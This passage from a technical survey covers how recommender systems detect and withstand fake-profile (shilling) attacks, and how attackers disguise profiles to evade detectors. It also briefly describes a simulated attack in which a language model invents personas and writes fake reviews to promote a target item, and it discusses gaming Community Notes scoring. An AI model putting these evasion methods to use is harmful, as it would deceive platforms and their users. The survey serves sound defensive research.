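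Williams also trained a decision tree to identify the type of attack. It classified 97.4% of the profiles correctly, but about 89.5% of the profiles were real, so labelling every profile as real would have achieved about 89.5% accuracy.

Later classifiers have reduced some of these weaknesses but not removed them. Sundar and colleagues describe one that gives more weight to the examples it got wrong in earlier rounds of training, which helps when fakes are rare, and others that combine the outputs of several classifiers. Yang added eight measures of which items a profile covers, such as the share of popular ones, because randomly chosen filler includes films that few people watch. Yang's review of earlier work found that several methods still failed when the filler size or the attack size was small. Williams had to assume that the MovieLens data contained no fake profiles except the simulated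 ones.

### How disguise defeats the measures

An attacker who knows the detection measures can change the profiles to evade them. Williams tested three disguises. Noise injection adds a small random amount to each filler rating, so that an average-attack profile follows the averages less closely. User shifting moves all of a profile's filler ratings up or down together, by a different amount for each profile, which makes the fakes less alike. Target shifting gives the target a rating one step below the maximum, because several measures start from the items with the maximum rating.

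Target shifting made little difference to detection. The other two disguises cut the true-positive rate for average attacks by more than 37% at small filler sizes. On a recommender with no detector, profiles disguised in these two ways were nearly as effective as the originals. This weakens one of the main arguments for such classifiers, that attackers who depart from the known patterns will have much less effect.

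One of the two remedies Williams tried changes the recommender so that it gives less weight to the similarity between two profiles when they share fewer than 50 ratings. Short fake profiles then lose most of their influence, and long ones are easier to detect. With this change and the classifier together, the largest prediction shift from any of the tested 1% attacks was 0.06, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender. Williams cautions that the combination may not work as well against attacks that use popular items, because those fake profiles share more ratings with real users.

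The other remedy is to monitor each item's average rating and flag the item when the average leaves the normal range for similar items. Disguising the filler ratings does not affect this test. At an attack size of 3%, it found every attacked film in three of the five groups tested. It was less reliable for films that already had high averages and a fair number of ratings, because more top ratings hardly moved their averages.

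*Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* notes that most detectors look for profiles that give their target the highest or lowest score, and presents a detector for attacks that rate it only somewhat above or below its average.

### Comparing two explanations of a profile

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, approached the problem through statistical theory. Their method follows Neyman and Pearson, who worked out in the 1930s how best to choose between two explanations of the same data. The detector needs one model of how real users rate and another of how an attacker fills in a profile. For a profile $x$ it calculates the likelihood ratio

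$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{genuine})}$$

and flags the profile if the ratio is above a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate, provided both models are correct.

As a simplified example of how the evidence builds up, suppose a fake profile gives a film its average rating, rounded to a whole mark, 70% of the time, and a real user does so 35% of the time. Suppose also that the ratings are independent, which is not quite true of real tastes. Each match then multiplies the ratio by 0.70/0.35, or 2, and each mismatch by 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. All four filler ratings of the fake profile in the earlier table match, so its ratio is 16. If there is one fake for every hundred real profiles, this one still has only about a 14% chance of being fake. A fake with 50 filler ratings, of which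 35 match, has a ratio of about 300,000.

An attacker can add noise so that only half of the filler ratings match. If the detector's attack model still uses a 70% match rate, a typical 50-film fake gets a ratio of 0.14, which counts as evidence that the profile is real. If the model uses 50% instead, the same profile gets a ratio of about 11, which is much weaker evidence than before but correctly favours a fake.

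Hurley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about actual attacks, finding that statistical tests readily detected the standard types. An attacker could design effective profiles that escaped every detection method then proposed, but a carefully designed statistical detector could find those too. The researchers left open whether a fake profile could be statistically identical to a real one and still promote its target. If it could, no detector that looks only at the ratings in single profiles would work, because every profile would be equally likely under both models, giving a ratio of 1.

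### What the detectors assume about the data

All of these detectors need a persistent profile, a lasting record of which ratings came from the same account. Without it, the target rating in the table would be a single 5 for an unpopular film, and a detector could not compare it with the account's filler ratings.

These measures also need many ratings in each profile, as the likelihood example shows. An attacker has to add those ratings to influence a user-based recommender, which gives the detector evidence to examine. On a site that ranked items by their average rating, an attacker could use accounts with a single rating each, and most of these measures would have too little data to work.

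RDMA, its variants and MeanVar also depend on an average for each item that is calculated mostly from honest ratings. Popular films have such an average, but a new product may have only a handful of ratings. A few dozen fake profiles can then determine the average that the detector compares them with.

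## How are groups of coordinated fake profiles found?

Group detectors look for traces that fake profiles share, so they can work even when each profile would pass the single-profile tests. An attacker usually needs many accounts to move a recommendation, and all of them have to rate the same target. The accounts often also have filler ratings chosen by the same rule and arrive within a few days of each other. Agreement on the target can stand out even when each rating is unremarkable by itself. If only 2% of the people who rate a film give it the top mark, and they rate independently, the chance that ten raters in a row all give it the top mark is $0.02^{10}$, or about 1 in $10^{17}$.

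### Mehta's principal component method

In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007), Mehta proposed a way to find such groups without labelled examples. The method, VarSelect, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table. VarSelect has four steps.

1. Put the ratings in a table with one row per user, and fill the blanks, for instance with zeros. Subtract each row's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that harsh and generous raters become comparable. Call the result $Z$.
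2. Calculate the covariance matrix $C = ZZ^{\top}/N$, where $N$ is the number of items. The entry $C_{u,v}$ is large when users $u$ and $v$ have high values for the same items.
3. Find the leading principal components, which are the vectors $x_k$ that satisfy $Cx_k = \lambda_k x_k$ for the largest values of $\lambda_k$. Each component gives every user a number, called a loading, that measures how strongly the user follows that pattern.
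4. For each user, add up the squared loadings on the first few components, $S_u = \sum_{k=1}^{l} x_{k,u}^2$, and flag the $r$ users with the lowest totals.

PCA normally treats the columns of a table as its variables. VarSelect treats the users as variables and selects those with the smallest coefficients, as Pang, Gao and colleagues explain in *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection* (2016).

Fakes have weak loadings even though an average attack works by resembling many real users. The recommender's similarity uses only the films that both people have rated, so close agreement on three films can produce a weight near 1. The loadings come from the covariance, which covers the whole catalogue and so depends heavily on how many films two people have both rated.

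A simplified example shows the effect. Imagine a catalogue of 1,000 films, of which 100 are popular. Each real user has rated 50 films, 40 of them popular. Each fake profile in an ordinary average attack rates 50 films chosen at random from the whole catalogue, so only about five are popular. To isolate the choice of films, count every rating as 1 and every blank as 0. If two users share $o$ films on average, the correlation between their rows is then

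$$\frac{o/1000 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95}$$

| Pair | Films in common, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two real users | 16.1 | 0.29 |
| Real user and average-attack profile | 2.5 | 0 |
| Real user and profile with only popular filler | 20 | 0.37 |

The leading component reflects real users' shared habit of rating popular films, which the average-attack profiles hardly follow. Mehta put more weight on how much the fake profiles resemble each other. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang, who developed the likelihood-ratio detector, concluded that the method succeeds because attackers differ from real users in which items they rate and what ratings they give.

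VarSelect performed very well against the standard attacks on MovieLens, even when they combined random, average and bandwagon profiles. It did better than Mehta's other method, probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which sorts users into clusters and discards the cluster whose members are most alike. In an average attack of size 10%, PLSA discarded the wrong cluster about a fifth of the time, which limited its true-positive rate to 80%.

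However, those tests gave VarSelect the exact number of fakes as $r$. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) and *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* both criticise this requirement. A 10% attack on the MovieLens set of 943 users has 94 fakes. If a site sets $r$ to 94 and the actual attack has nine, precision cannot exceed 10%. If there is no attack, all 94 flagged users are genuine. Detectors that split the users into clusters and treat the smallest as fake have the same flaw, because there is always a smallest cluster, even when there is no attack.

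### How popular filler defeats it

Hurley and colleagues also devised an attack that exploits the method's dependence on item choice. Like the average attack, the average-over-popular attack gives each filler item its average rating, but it uses only the most popular items as filler, such as the top 10%. These fakes, shown in the last row of the table, share more films with a real user than real users share with each other. With 1,000 real users and ten fakes, each fake's loading on the leading component would be about 28% higher than a real user's. VarSelect flags the lowest loadings, so it would flag real users instead.

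Flagging unusually high loadings as well would catch some of these fakes, along with real people who mostly watch hits. The fakes also differ from real users in how rarely they rate less popular films. In the example, such films make up a fifth of a real user's ratings, but the only one the fake rates is the target. Hurley and colleagues detected the attack with a statistical model of how people rate. Detection is harder when there are few fakes. *Defending Grey Attacks* reports low precision and a low true-positive rate for a later clustering method against small attacks of this type.

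An attacker can also make the fakes less alike. At the 2009 ACM RecSys conference, Zunping Cheng and Neil Hurley presented an attack on recommenders that group similar users. The fake profiles have low similarity to each other, and the attacker can easily disguise them from PCA while keeping the attack effective. *Shilling Attack Detection* describes a method that focuses on the filler ratings. It maps profiles by their differences, then looks for clusters. *Defending Grey Attacks* found that a method of this kind failed when the fakes rated few items.

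Despite these limits, Mehta built the idea into a recommender that ignores suspicious users during training, and other researchers have applied related spectral methods to the internal activity of neural networks.

### Watching the item instead of the users

Disguising the filler doesn't hide the ratings that the target receives. In 2006, Zhang and colleagues proposed treating an item's ratings as a time series, according to Si and Li in their survey *Shilling attacks against collaborative recommender systems*. The detector groups consecutive ratings into windows and calculates two numbers for each window, the average rating and the entropy:

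$$H = -\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of ratings in the window that equal $s$. Entropy is high when ratings vary and zero when they are all the same, so a burst of identical top ratings raises the average and lowers the entropy.

A detector needs a threshold for how large a change is suspicious. Factories use statistical process control to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Applied to ratings, this method sets the upper limit for the average of a window of $n$ ratings at $\mu + 3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the usual average and standard deviation. Williams tested a method that monitors item averages on the same principle. In the made-up example below, a film's ratings normally average 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and eight fake profiles give it 5.

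| Window | Average | Upper limit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real ratings | 2.30 | 3.15 | 1.85 |
| 2 real and 8 fake | 4.50 | 3.15 | 0.92 |
| 92 real and 8 fake | 2.52 | 2.57 | 2.10 |

The attack is visible in the small window but not in the large one, where the entropy even rises. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) makes the same criticism of time-based methods in general, that they assume the fakes arrive within a short period and that their results depend on the interval chosen. Si and Li describe a later method that adjusts the interval to group as many consecutive attack ratings as possible. However, if the attacker adds only one fake for every nine real ratings, the average in a ten-rating window is 2.57, well within the limit.

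Checking many items also produces false alarms. If window averages follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary window in 740 exceeds the upper limit by chance. A single check of all 1,682 films in the MovieLens set would therefore flag about two of them even without an attack.

Liu and colleagues try to separate attacks from ordinary surges with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from earlier ones and then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. They measure how far the actual sum of an item's ratings deviates from the predicted sum, both in total and per rating. The detector flags a period as an attack only when both deviations are abnormal, because a few extreme ratings produce a large deviation per rating but a small total, while a sudden rise in popularity can produce a large total but a normal deviation per rating. It then looks for suspicious users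 among those who rated the item in that period.

Real people can trigger both conditions. In autumn 2008, video-game fans converged on Spore's online shop page to protest against the game's copy-protection software. Their reviews probably distorted recommendations for some time, but the accounts were real. A time-series detector can show that something unusual happened to an item, but it cannot distinguish a campaign of fake accounts from a protest.

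### From the target back to its raters

Target-item analysis looks for the item that a group of fake profiles is promoting and uses it to clear users who were flagged by mistake. In the version that Si and Li call RD-TIA, the detector first flags suspects by measuring how far each profile's ratings are from other people's (RDMA) and how similar the profile is to its neighbours (DegSim). It then looks for an item that an unusual number of suspects gave the top rating, and clears the suspects who didn't give it that rating.

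Suppose the first stage flags 100 users, ten of them fake, for a precision of 10%. All ten fakes gave an obscure film the top mark, and so did two of the 90 real users flagged. If the second stage keeps only these 12 users, precision rises to 83%. But counting top marks alone could pick the wrong film. If 40% of real users give a popular film the top mark, that film will have 36 top marks from the real users flagged, far more than the obscure film's 12. The second stage therefore has to compare each film's count with the number expected for that film. It also cannot recover fakes that the first stage missed. According to Liu and colleagues, a related method that starts with a trained classifier has high precision but a low true-positive rate.

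Another detector, UnRAP, finds the target from the most suspicious users. As Sundar and colleagues note, it adapts a score that biologists used to find patterns in gene data:

$$H_v(u) = \frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i} - e_{u,i})^2}{\sum_i (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)^2}$$

Here $e_{u,i} = \bar r_u + (\bar r_i - \bar r)$ is the rating we would expect given how generously the user rates and how highly the item is rated overall. $\bar r$ is the average of all ratings, and the sums cover the items that $u$ has rated. The score is high when these expected ratings explain little of the variation in the user's ratings. UnRAP ranks all users by this score, takes the top ten, and treats the item on which they deviate most as the target. It then slides a window of ten users down the ranking, one user at a time, until the window's combined deviation on that item reaches zero. Finally, it clears users above that point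 who did not rate the target or who rated it in the opposite direction. According to *Defending Grey Attacks*, UnRAP works well on random and average attacks but poorly on bandwagon attacks with little filler.

All these methods need several fakes with the same target. Pang and colleagues argue that many real attacks are smaller and unconnected, because phone checks and purchase requirements make hundreds of accounts expensive. A writer might hire a few readers to praise a book while unrelated sellers attack their own competitors. Pang and colleagues therefore split the rating matrix $M$ into three parts:

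$$M = X + Y + Z$$

$X$ contains people's true tastes, which the method assumes depend on only a few factors. $Y$ contains a small number of malicious ratings, and $Z$ contains small random errors. The method estimates all three and flags any user with a non-zero entry in $Y$. It doesn't need the fake profiles to share a pattern. However, a single rating that the few factors cannot explain is enough to flag someone, so this method, like earlier ones, is likely to flag honest users with eccentric tastes.

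### Accounts that keep appearing together

A business that sells fake ratings has a reason to reuse its accounts, since creating new ones costs money. The same accounts then rate many customers' products. To find them, researchers build a graph with accounts on one side, items on the other, and a link for each rating, purchase or "like". Accounts that share many items form a dense subgraph, a part of the graph with unusually many links.

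CopyCatch, which Beutel and colleagues developed for Facebook in 2013, looks for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. Facebook put it into use on its network of more than a billion users. An attacker can stay below CopyCatch's thresholds by using smaller groups or spreading the likes over time, but then gets less from each account.

FRAUDAR, published by Hooi and colleagues in 2016, ignores timing and measures density. *No Place to Hide* (2018) gives the general form of such a measure:

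$$F = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in E} S_{i,j} + \sum_{i \in V} S_i}{|V|}$$

$V$ is the set of accounts and items in the subgraph, and $E$ is the set of links between them. $S_{i,j}$ is the suspicion score of a link, and $S_i$ is the suspicion score of an account or item. Suppose each link scores 1 and each account or item scores 0. If 20 fake accounts all rate the same ten products, the subgraph has 200 links among 30 accounts and products, so its density is 6.7. If each account also rates ten ordinary products as camouflage, half of its activity looks normal, but the density of the original group is still 6.7 because the extra links lead outside it.

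FRAUDAR also gives less weight to links with popular items, so that users who like the same popular items are less likely to look suspicious. It repeatedly removes the account or item that contributes least to the density of the remaining group, and returns the densest group it encounters. That group is always at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. So if a fraud group is more than twice as dense as any group of honest users and items, FRAUDAR cannot return a purely honest group. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

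The guarantee does not cover every disguise. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) uses the term "synchrony" for how completely a group's accounts connect to the same items. Fraudsters can reduce synchrony by giving each account only some of the group's targets. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found that FRAUDAR was vulnerable to this tactic. It also describes a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed 20 customers. Only about three in a million of the possible links within that group existed, close to the figure for legitimate users. Fraudsters can also trick real users into following their customers, which mixes honest accounts into the suspicious group.

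Density is also a poor way to detect a single push attack. The MovieLens set has 100,000 ratings among 2,625 users and films, a density of 38. Fifty fakes that share only their target form a group with a density of about 1, and random filler ratings add little to it. These methods are therefore better at catching vendors who serve many customers than a seller who promotes one product.

*Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) narrows the search to accounts that reviewed one product, such as a horoscope app on Google Play, and links them by their other shared activity. An algorithm then repeatedly cuts the network where the connections are weakest and treats each dense part as the possible work of a separate fraudster. *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019) describes a detector that uses other evidence, building its graph from information that different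 records share.

*Dupin* (2025) describes work with Grab, a payment and food-delivery company in Southeast Asia, where small groups make repeated transactions to abuse coupons and rebates. Companies like Grab may need to search graphs with billions of links within seconds. Giving more weight to larger payments also helps reveal collusion, but film ratings don't include payment amounts.

### Graph neural networks

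A graph neural network can learn suspicious patterns from labelled examples, so its designers need not choose a density formula. The network starts with a list of numbers describing each account and item, then repeatedly combines each list with the lists of linked accounts or items. After two rounds, an account's numbers can reflect the behaviour of other accounts that rated the same items.

In August 2026, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur presented a detector of this kind in *TH-GNN*. It represents users, reviews and items separately, and uses the time and text of each review and the gaps between each user's reviews. They tested it on four data sets against five simulated attacks. In one of these, Agent4SR, a language model invents a persona, writes 10 to 20 plausible reviews with matching ratings, and gives the target the highest rating.

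The reported F1 scores combine precision $P$ and the true-positive rate $T$ as $2PT/(P+T)$. The average over all attacks and data sets was 0.870. Against Agent4SR, the score was 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector. The links and dates therefore seem to help when the fake reviews are fluent.

The false-positive rate against Agent4SR was below 4.5%, but that limit is too loose to show whether the detector would be useful against a small attack. The smallest attack had five fakes for every 1,000 real users. At a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the detector would flag 45 of those real users, so even if it found all five fakes, precision would be 10% and F1 only 0.18. A high F1 at this attack size requires a false-positive rate far below 1%. The timing evidence also calls for caution, because the dates on simulated fakes come from the simulation and not from an attacker trying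 to avoid detection.

### How the detectors are tested

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) explains that most recommender data sets do not label fake profiles, so researchers commonly assume that the existing data are genuine and add the fakes themselves, as Williams did. Methods such as VarSelect can run without labels, but their developers still need them to measure how well the methods work.

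Assuming that every profile already in a data set is real can distort a detector's scores in either direction. Suppose a data set already contains 20 unknown fakes, and researchers add 50 of their own. A detector that finds all 70 and flags no real users will have a recorded precision of only 71%, because the researchers count the 20 as real users. A detector that finds only the 50 simulated fakes will have a recorded true-positive rate of 100%, although the correct figure is 71%.

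Simulated attacks probably inflate the scores more often. Researchers usually generate them from the few standard types, and a detector may learn a side effect of the simulation, such as the identical profile lengths that probably helped LengthVar in Williams's tests. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift* warns that user-focused detectors recognise only known attacks and may fail on new or mixed ones. The average-over-popular attack shows how much one change in the filler can affect detection.

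Large simulated attacks also inflate a detector's precision, which falls as fakes become rarer. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% would have a precision of about 75% in a 10% attack on the 943 MovieLens users, but only about 22% in a 1% attack.

Detection results from one data set may not apply to another. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) tested the same detector on several data sets and found that its performance depended heavily on the data. The detector found most types of fake profile fairly well in FilmTrust's film ratings but had difficulty on Yelp. Fakes were generally easier to find in dense data, where users have rated a larger share of the items. Much of this literature relies on MovieLens, which contains about 6% of the possible ratings, so the reported scores may overstate how well detectors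 would work for a shop with millions of products and few ratings per customer.

The Facebook, Twitter and Grab systems dealt with real fraud, so they are valuable evidence that group detection can work outside simulations. But investigators can usually check only the accounts that a detector flags. This lets them estimate its precision but not its true-positive rate, because nobody knows how many fake accounts it missed.

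## Can a recommender limit the harm of fake profiles it has not found?

Robust aggregation changes the recommender's calculation so that undetected fake profiles can move the result only a little, as long as they make up a small share of the data.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose nine real users have rated a film. One gave it a 1, six gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. The table shows three ways of summarising the ratings as fake profiles add 5s. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and the two highest ratings and averages the rest.

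| Ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 real | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 9 real and 2 fake | 2.64 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 9 real and 4 fake | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2 |
| 9 real and 10 fake | 3.63 | 3.73 | 5 |

The trimmed mean works well as long as it drops all the fakes, but with four fakes, two remain in the calculation. The median stays at 2 with up to four fakes and rises only to 3 with eight, but it jumps to 5 once the fakes outnumber the real users.

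The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. For the mean it is practically zero, because a single extreme value is enough. For a trimmed mean that drops 20% of the values at each end it is about 20%, and for the median it is 50%. Ratings have a maximum, so one 5 among a thousand ratings hardly affects a mean. The median is still useful because it is guaranteed to stay within the range of the real ratings as long as the fakes are a minority.

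Fake ratings are often not a minority. Eight fakes are enough to outnumber the real ratings of a film that has seven, and in a user-based recommender the fakes need a majority only among the neighbours. In the earlier worked example, two of Ana's three neighbours were fake, and her predicted rating was 3.53. Using the median of the neighbours' deviations instead of their weighted average would have raised it to 4.6. Medians also lose detail, because a shop cannot use them to rank hundreds of products that all have a median of 4.

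### Robust matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, normally minimises the squared prediction error. An error of three marks then counts nine times as much as an error of one. M-estimators, a family of methods from robust statistics, reduce the effect of large errors. A standard choice replaces the square of the error $e$ with

$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le c \\ c|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 & \text{if } |e| > c \end{cases}$$

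Increasing an error beyond the threshold $c$ does not increase its influence on the result. For the film with two fakes, this method with $c = 1$ gives 2.38, which is between the median and the mean.

In *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) built a matrix factorisation method on M-estimators, which reduce the influence of large errors. The method could recommend better than existing algorithms, but they concluded that the M-estimators did not make recommendations significantly more stable. A likely reason is that fake ratings need not produce large errors. If an obscure film has ten real ratings of 2 and fifty fake ratings of 5, training fits the model's parameters for the film to the fakes, and the real ratings become the outliers.

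Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, applied trimming to the same model. Least trimmed squares fits only the ratings with the smallest errors and ignores the rest, so an outlier has no effect on the fit. For the obscure film, however, it could ignore the real users' ratings.

VarSelect SVD, which Mehta and Nejdl published in 2008, uses the VarSelect detector to decide which users should not influence the factorisation. It judges whole profiles rather than judging each rating by its error, but its protection depends on the detector. Average-over-popular profiles, which VarSelect tends not to flag, would still take part in training.

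### Influence that raters have to earn

Paul Resnick, one of the designers of GroupLens, later returned to the problem of dishonest raters. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the influence limiter. It gives new raters very little influence and increases it as their ratings prove useful. The system keeps a separate account of this for each person who receives recommendations, such as Ana:

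1. When someone rates a film that Ana has not yet rated, the system records how much the rating changes her prediction.
2. When Ana rates the film herself, the system checks whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate, and adds the gain or loss to the rater's balance.
3. On the next film, the system limits the rater's influence so that the worst possible damage is no more than the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance of $c/n$.

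Here $n$ is the number of fake profiles the system should withstand, and $c$ is the total damage they are allowed to do. If $n$ is 100 and $c$ is 10, a newcomer starts with a balance of 0.1. The system predicts a 0.4 chance that Ana will like a film, and the newcomer's rating would raise this to 0.9. One way to enforce the limit is to move the prediction only a tenth of the way, to 0.45. If Ana likes the film, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.30 and the newcomer's balance rises to about 0.16. If she dislikes it, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.20 and the balance drops to about 0.06.

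No rater can cause more than $c/n$ of net damage, so $n$ fake profiles together can cause at most $c$. Resnick and Sami call this $(n, c)$-robustness. The guarantee holds under mild technical assumptions about the attack and requires no minimum number or share of honest raters. A rater who wants the most influence does best by rating honestly.

This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers, so the system loses some useful information from their ratings. The loss from each newcomer is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. If $c$ stays at 10, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 triples that limit. Resnick and Sami also proved that any equally robust system must, in the worst case, lose an amount of the same order. The system needs many ratings to distinguish a well-informed rater from a random guesser, so it has to restrict both. Therefore, no useful recommender can withstand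 an unlimited number of fakes.

The bound covers only net damage, which is an important limitation when the aim is promotion. An account can build up credit by rating many films accurately and then use it on one false rating. Ana's predictions are no worse on balance, but the seller has still promoted the product. The bound also covers only the immediate change in a prediction, and a false rating may distort later predictions too.

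*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) addresses a related problem, in which members of a community repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Under its protocol, the worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

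### A bound for some algorithms but not for nearest neighbours

The influence limiter adds a safeguard to an existing recommender. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, asked whether some recommenders are robust without one. They considered algorithms that learn a probability for every possible set of ratings a user might give. Such an algorithm is linear if the probabilities it learns from two data sets together are the average of those it would learn from each, weighted by size. With a fake share $r$ of all profiles, this means

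$$P_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,P_{\text{real}} + r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

For a user who has rated $m$ products, they proved that

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fakes. This standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is zero when they agree. The bound holds because $P_{\text{all}}$ is never smaller than $(1-r)P_{\text{real}}$, so the divergence over a user's whole sequence of ratings cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$, however long the sequence is. That total is the sum of the divergences at each step, so the average shrinks as $m$ grows. In practice, each new rating from a real user makes it clearer that the fake part of the data describes them badly.

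When ratings run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in a user's predictions is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

With 10% fakes, the limit is about 0.05 after 21 ratings, so a system that correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time would still be right about 75% of the time. For the largest attack in Lam and Riedl's experiment, with 1.3% fakes, three ratings would bring the limit below 0.05.

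The bound holds whatever ratings the fake profiles contain, even if the attackers coordinate and know all the real data. It assumes that the user's tastes follow the pattern the algorithm learned from real users. It limits only the average distortion, and Yan and Van Roy point out that it gives no assurance about any particular product. The fakes could concentrate all the distortion the bound allows on their target. With 10% fakes, that would allow a typical shift of 0.23 for that product, or nearly a full mark on a five-point scale.

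Nearest-neighbour methods have no such bound. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all real users agree about every product, but each has rated only some of them. Attackers copy every real profile and fill its gaps with the opposite of the real opinion. Whichever products a new user rates, the copies match those ratings as well as the originals do, so they remain among the neighbours. The root-mean-square change stays at 0.24 no matter how many products the user rates. With a linear algorithm and the same half-fake data, the change would be below 0.06 after a hundred ratings.

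Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They trained each one on 4,000 real users plus enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fakes promoted half the films. The linear algorithm and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data both stayed within the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The first two were also more accurate than the nearest-neighbour method for users with long histories. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, although they had not been tuned for accuracy.

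### Training against attacks, and voting over subsamples

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in training. In a common form, the developer repeatedly finds the small change $\delta$ to the model's numbers $\theta$ that does the most harm, then adjusts the model to reduce the error despite that change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + \delta)$$

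Another form adds simulated fake profiles to the training data. Both forms prepare the model for simulated attacks, but a real attacker may do something else. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to empirical defences in general, because attackers can adapt to each new one.

PORE has a guarantee against any set of fake ratings. It draws many random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each sample, and combines their votes on what to show each user. If the samples are small and the fakes are few, many samples contain no fakes, and an attacker can't affect the votes of the recommenders trained on them.

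On a hypothetical site with 943 real users, ten fakes and samples of 50 profiles, about 59% of the samples that include Ana contain no fake. A film that would get 90% of the recommenders' votes for her without an attack still gets at least 0.59 × 90%, or 53%, even if every recommender trained on a fake votes against it. A target that no clean recommender would suggest can get at most the other 41%. The film therefore stays ahead of the target, as would any film with more than about 70% of the votes before the attack.

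Jia and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee for the whole list. If $\Gamma_u$ is the set of $N$ items that PORE recommends to user $u$ without an attack, and $\Gamma'_u$ the set it recommends with at most $e$ fakes, then

$$|\Gamma_u \cap \Gamma'_u| \ge k$$

where $k$ depends on the user and on $e$. In other words, at least $k$ of the original recommendations survive. The same method can count how many items a user really likes must remain, which puts a floor under the quality of the recommendations. Training a recommender on every possible sample would be impractical, so PORE trains a limited number and estimates bounds on the vote shares.

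On three MovieLens data sets, PORE recommended about as well as an ordinary system when there was no attack. But its guarantee addresses attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, and a seller needs only one place in the list. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of ten recommendations will survive an attack, a push attack can succeed by putting its target in the tenth place.

### Community Notes: rewarding agreement across viewpoints

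The social network X uses matrix factorisation to decide which fact-checks to display. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses a similar algorithm. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its core as

$$\hat r_{u,n} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

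Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ measures how generous rater $u$ is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The note's helpfulness score is $i_n$. X displays a note only if this score exceeds about 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

If we hold the raters' numbers fixed, scoring a note means fitting a line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height at the neutral point determines $i_n$. The made-up examples below set $\mu$ to 0.17, assume equally generous raters, and ignore training's penalties on large values.

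| Raters at viewpoint −0.5 | Raters at viewpoint +0.5 | Share rating it helpful | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful | 10 not helpful | 91% | 0.33 |
| 100 helpful | 5 helpful, 5 not helpful | 95% | 0.58 |
| 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.83 |

In the first row, adding another thousand supporters at −0.5 would not change the score, so the method resists a crowd from one side far better than a vote count does. The second row shows a weakness, because five raters on the other side were enough to lift the note above 0.40. The system infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an attacker who controls several accounts could build up rating histories that make them look like opponents.

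Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X measured this risk in simulations on X's published data. Among notes that scored below the median, fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% above the threshold. The figure was 31.6% among all notes below the threshold, but zero among those that scored below −0.05. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, because it can tilt the fitted line.

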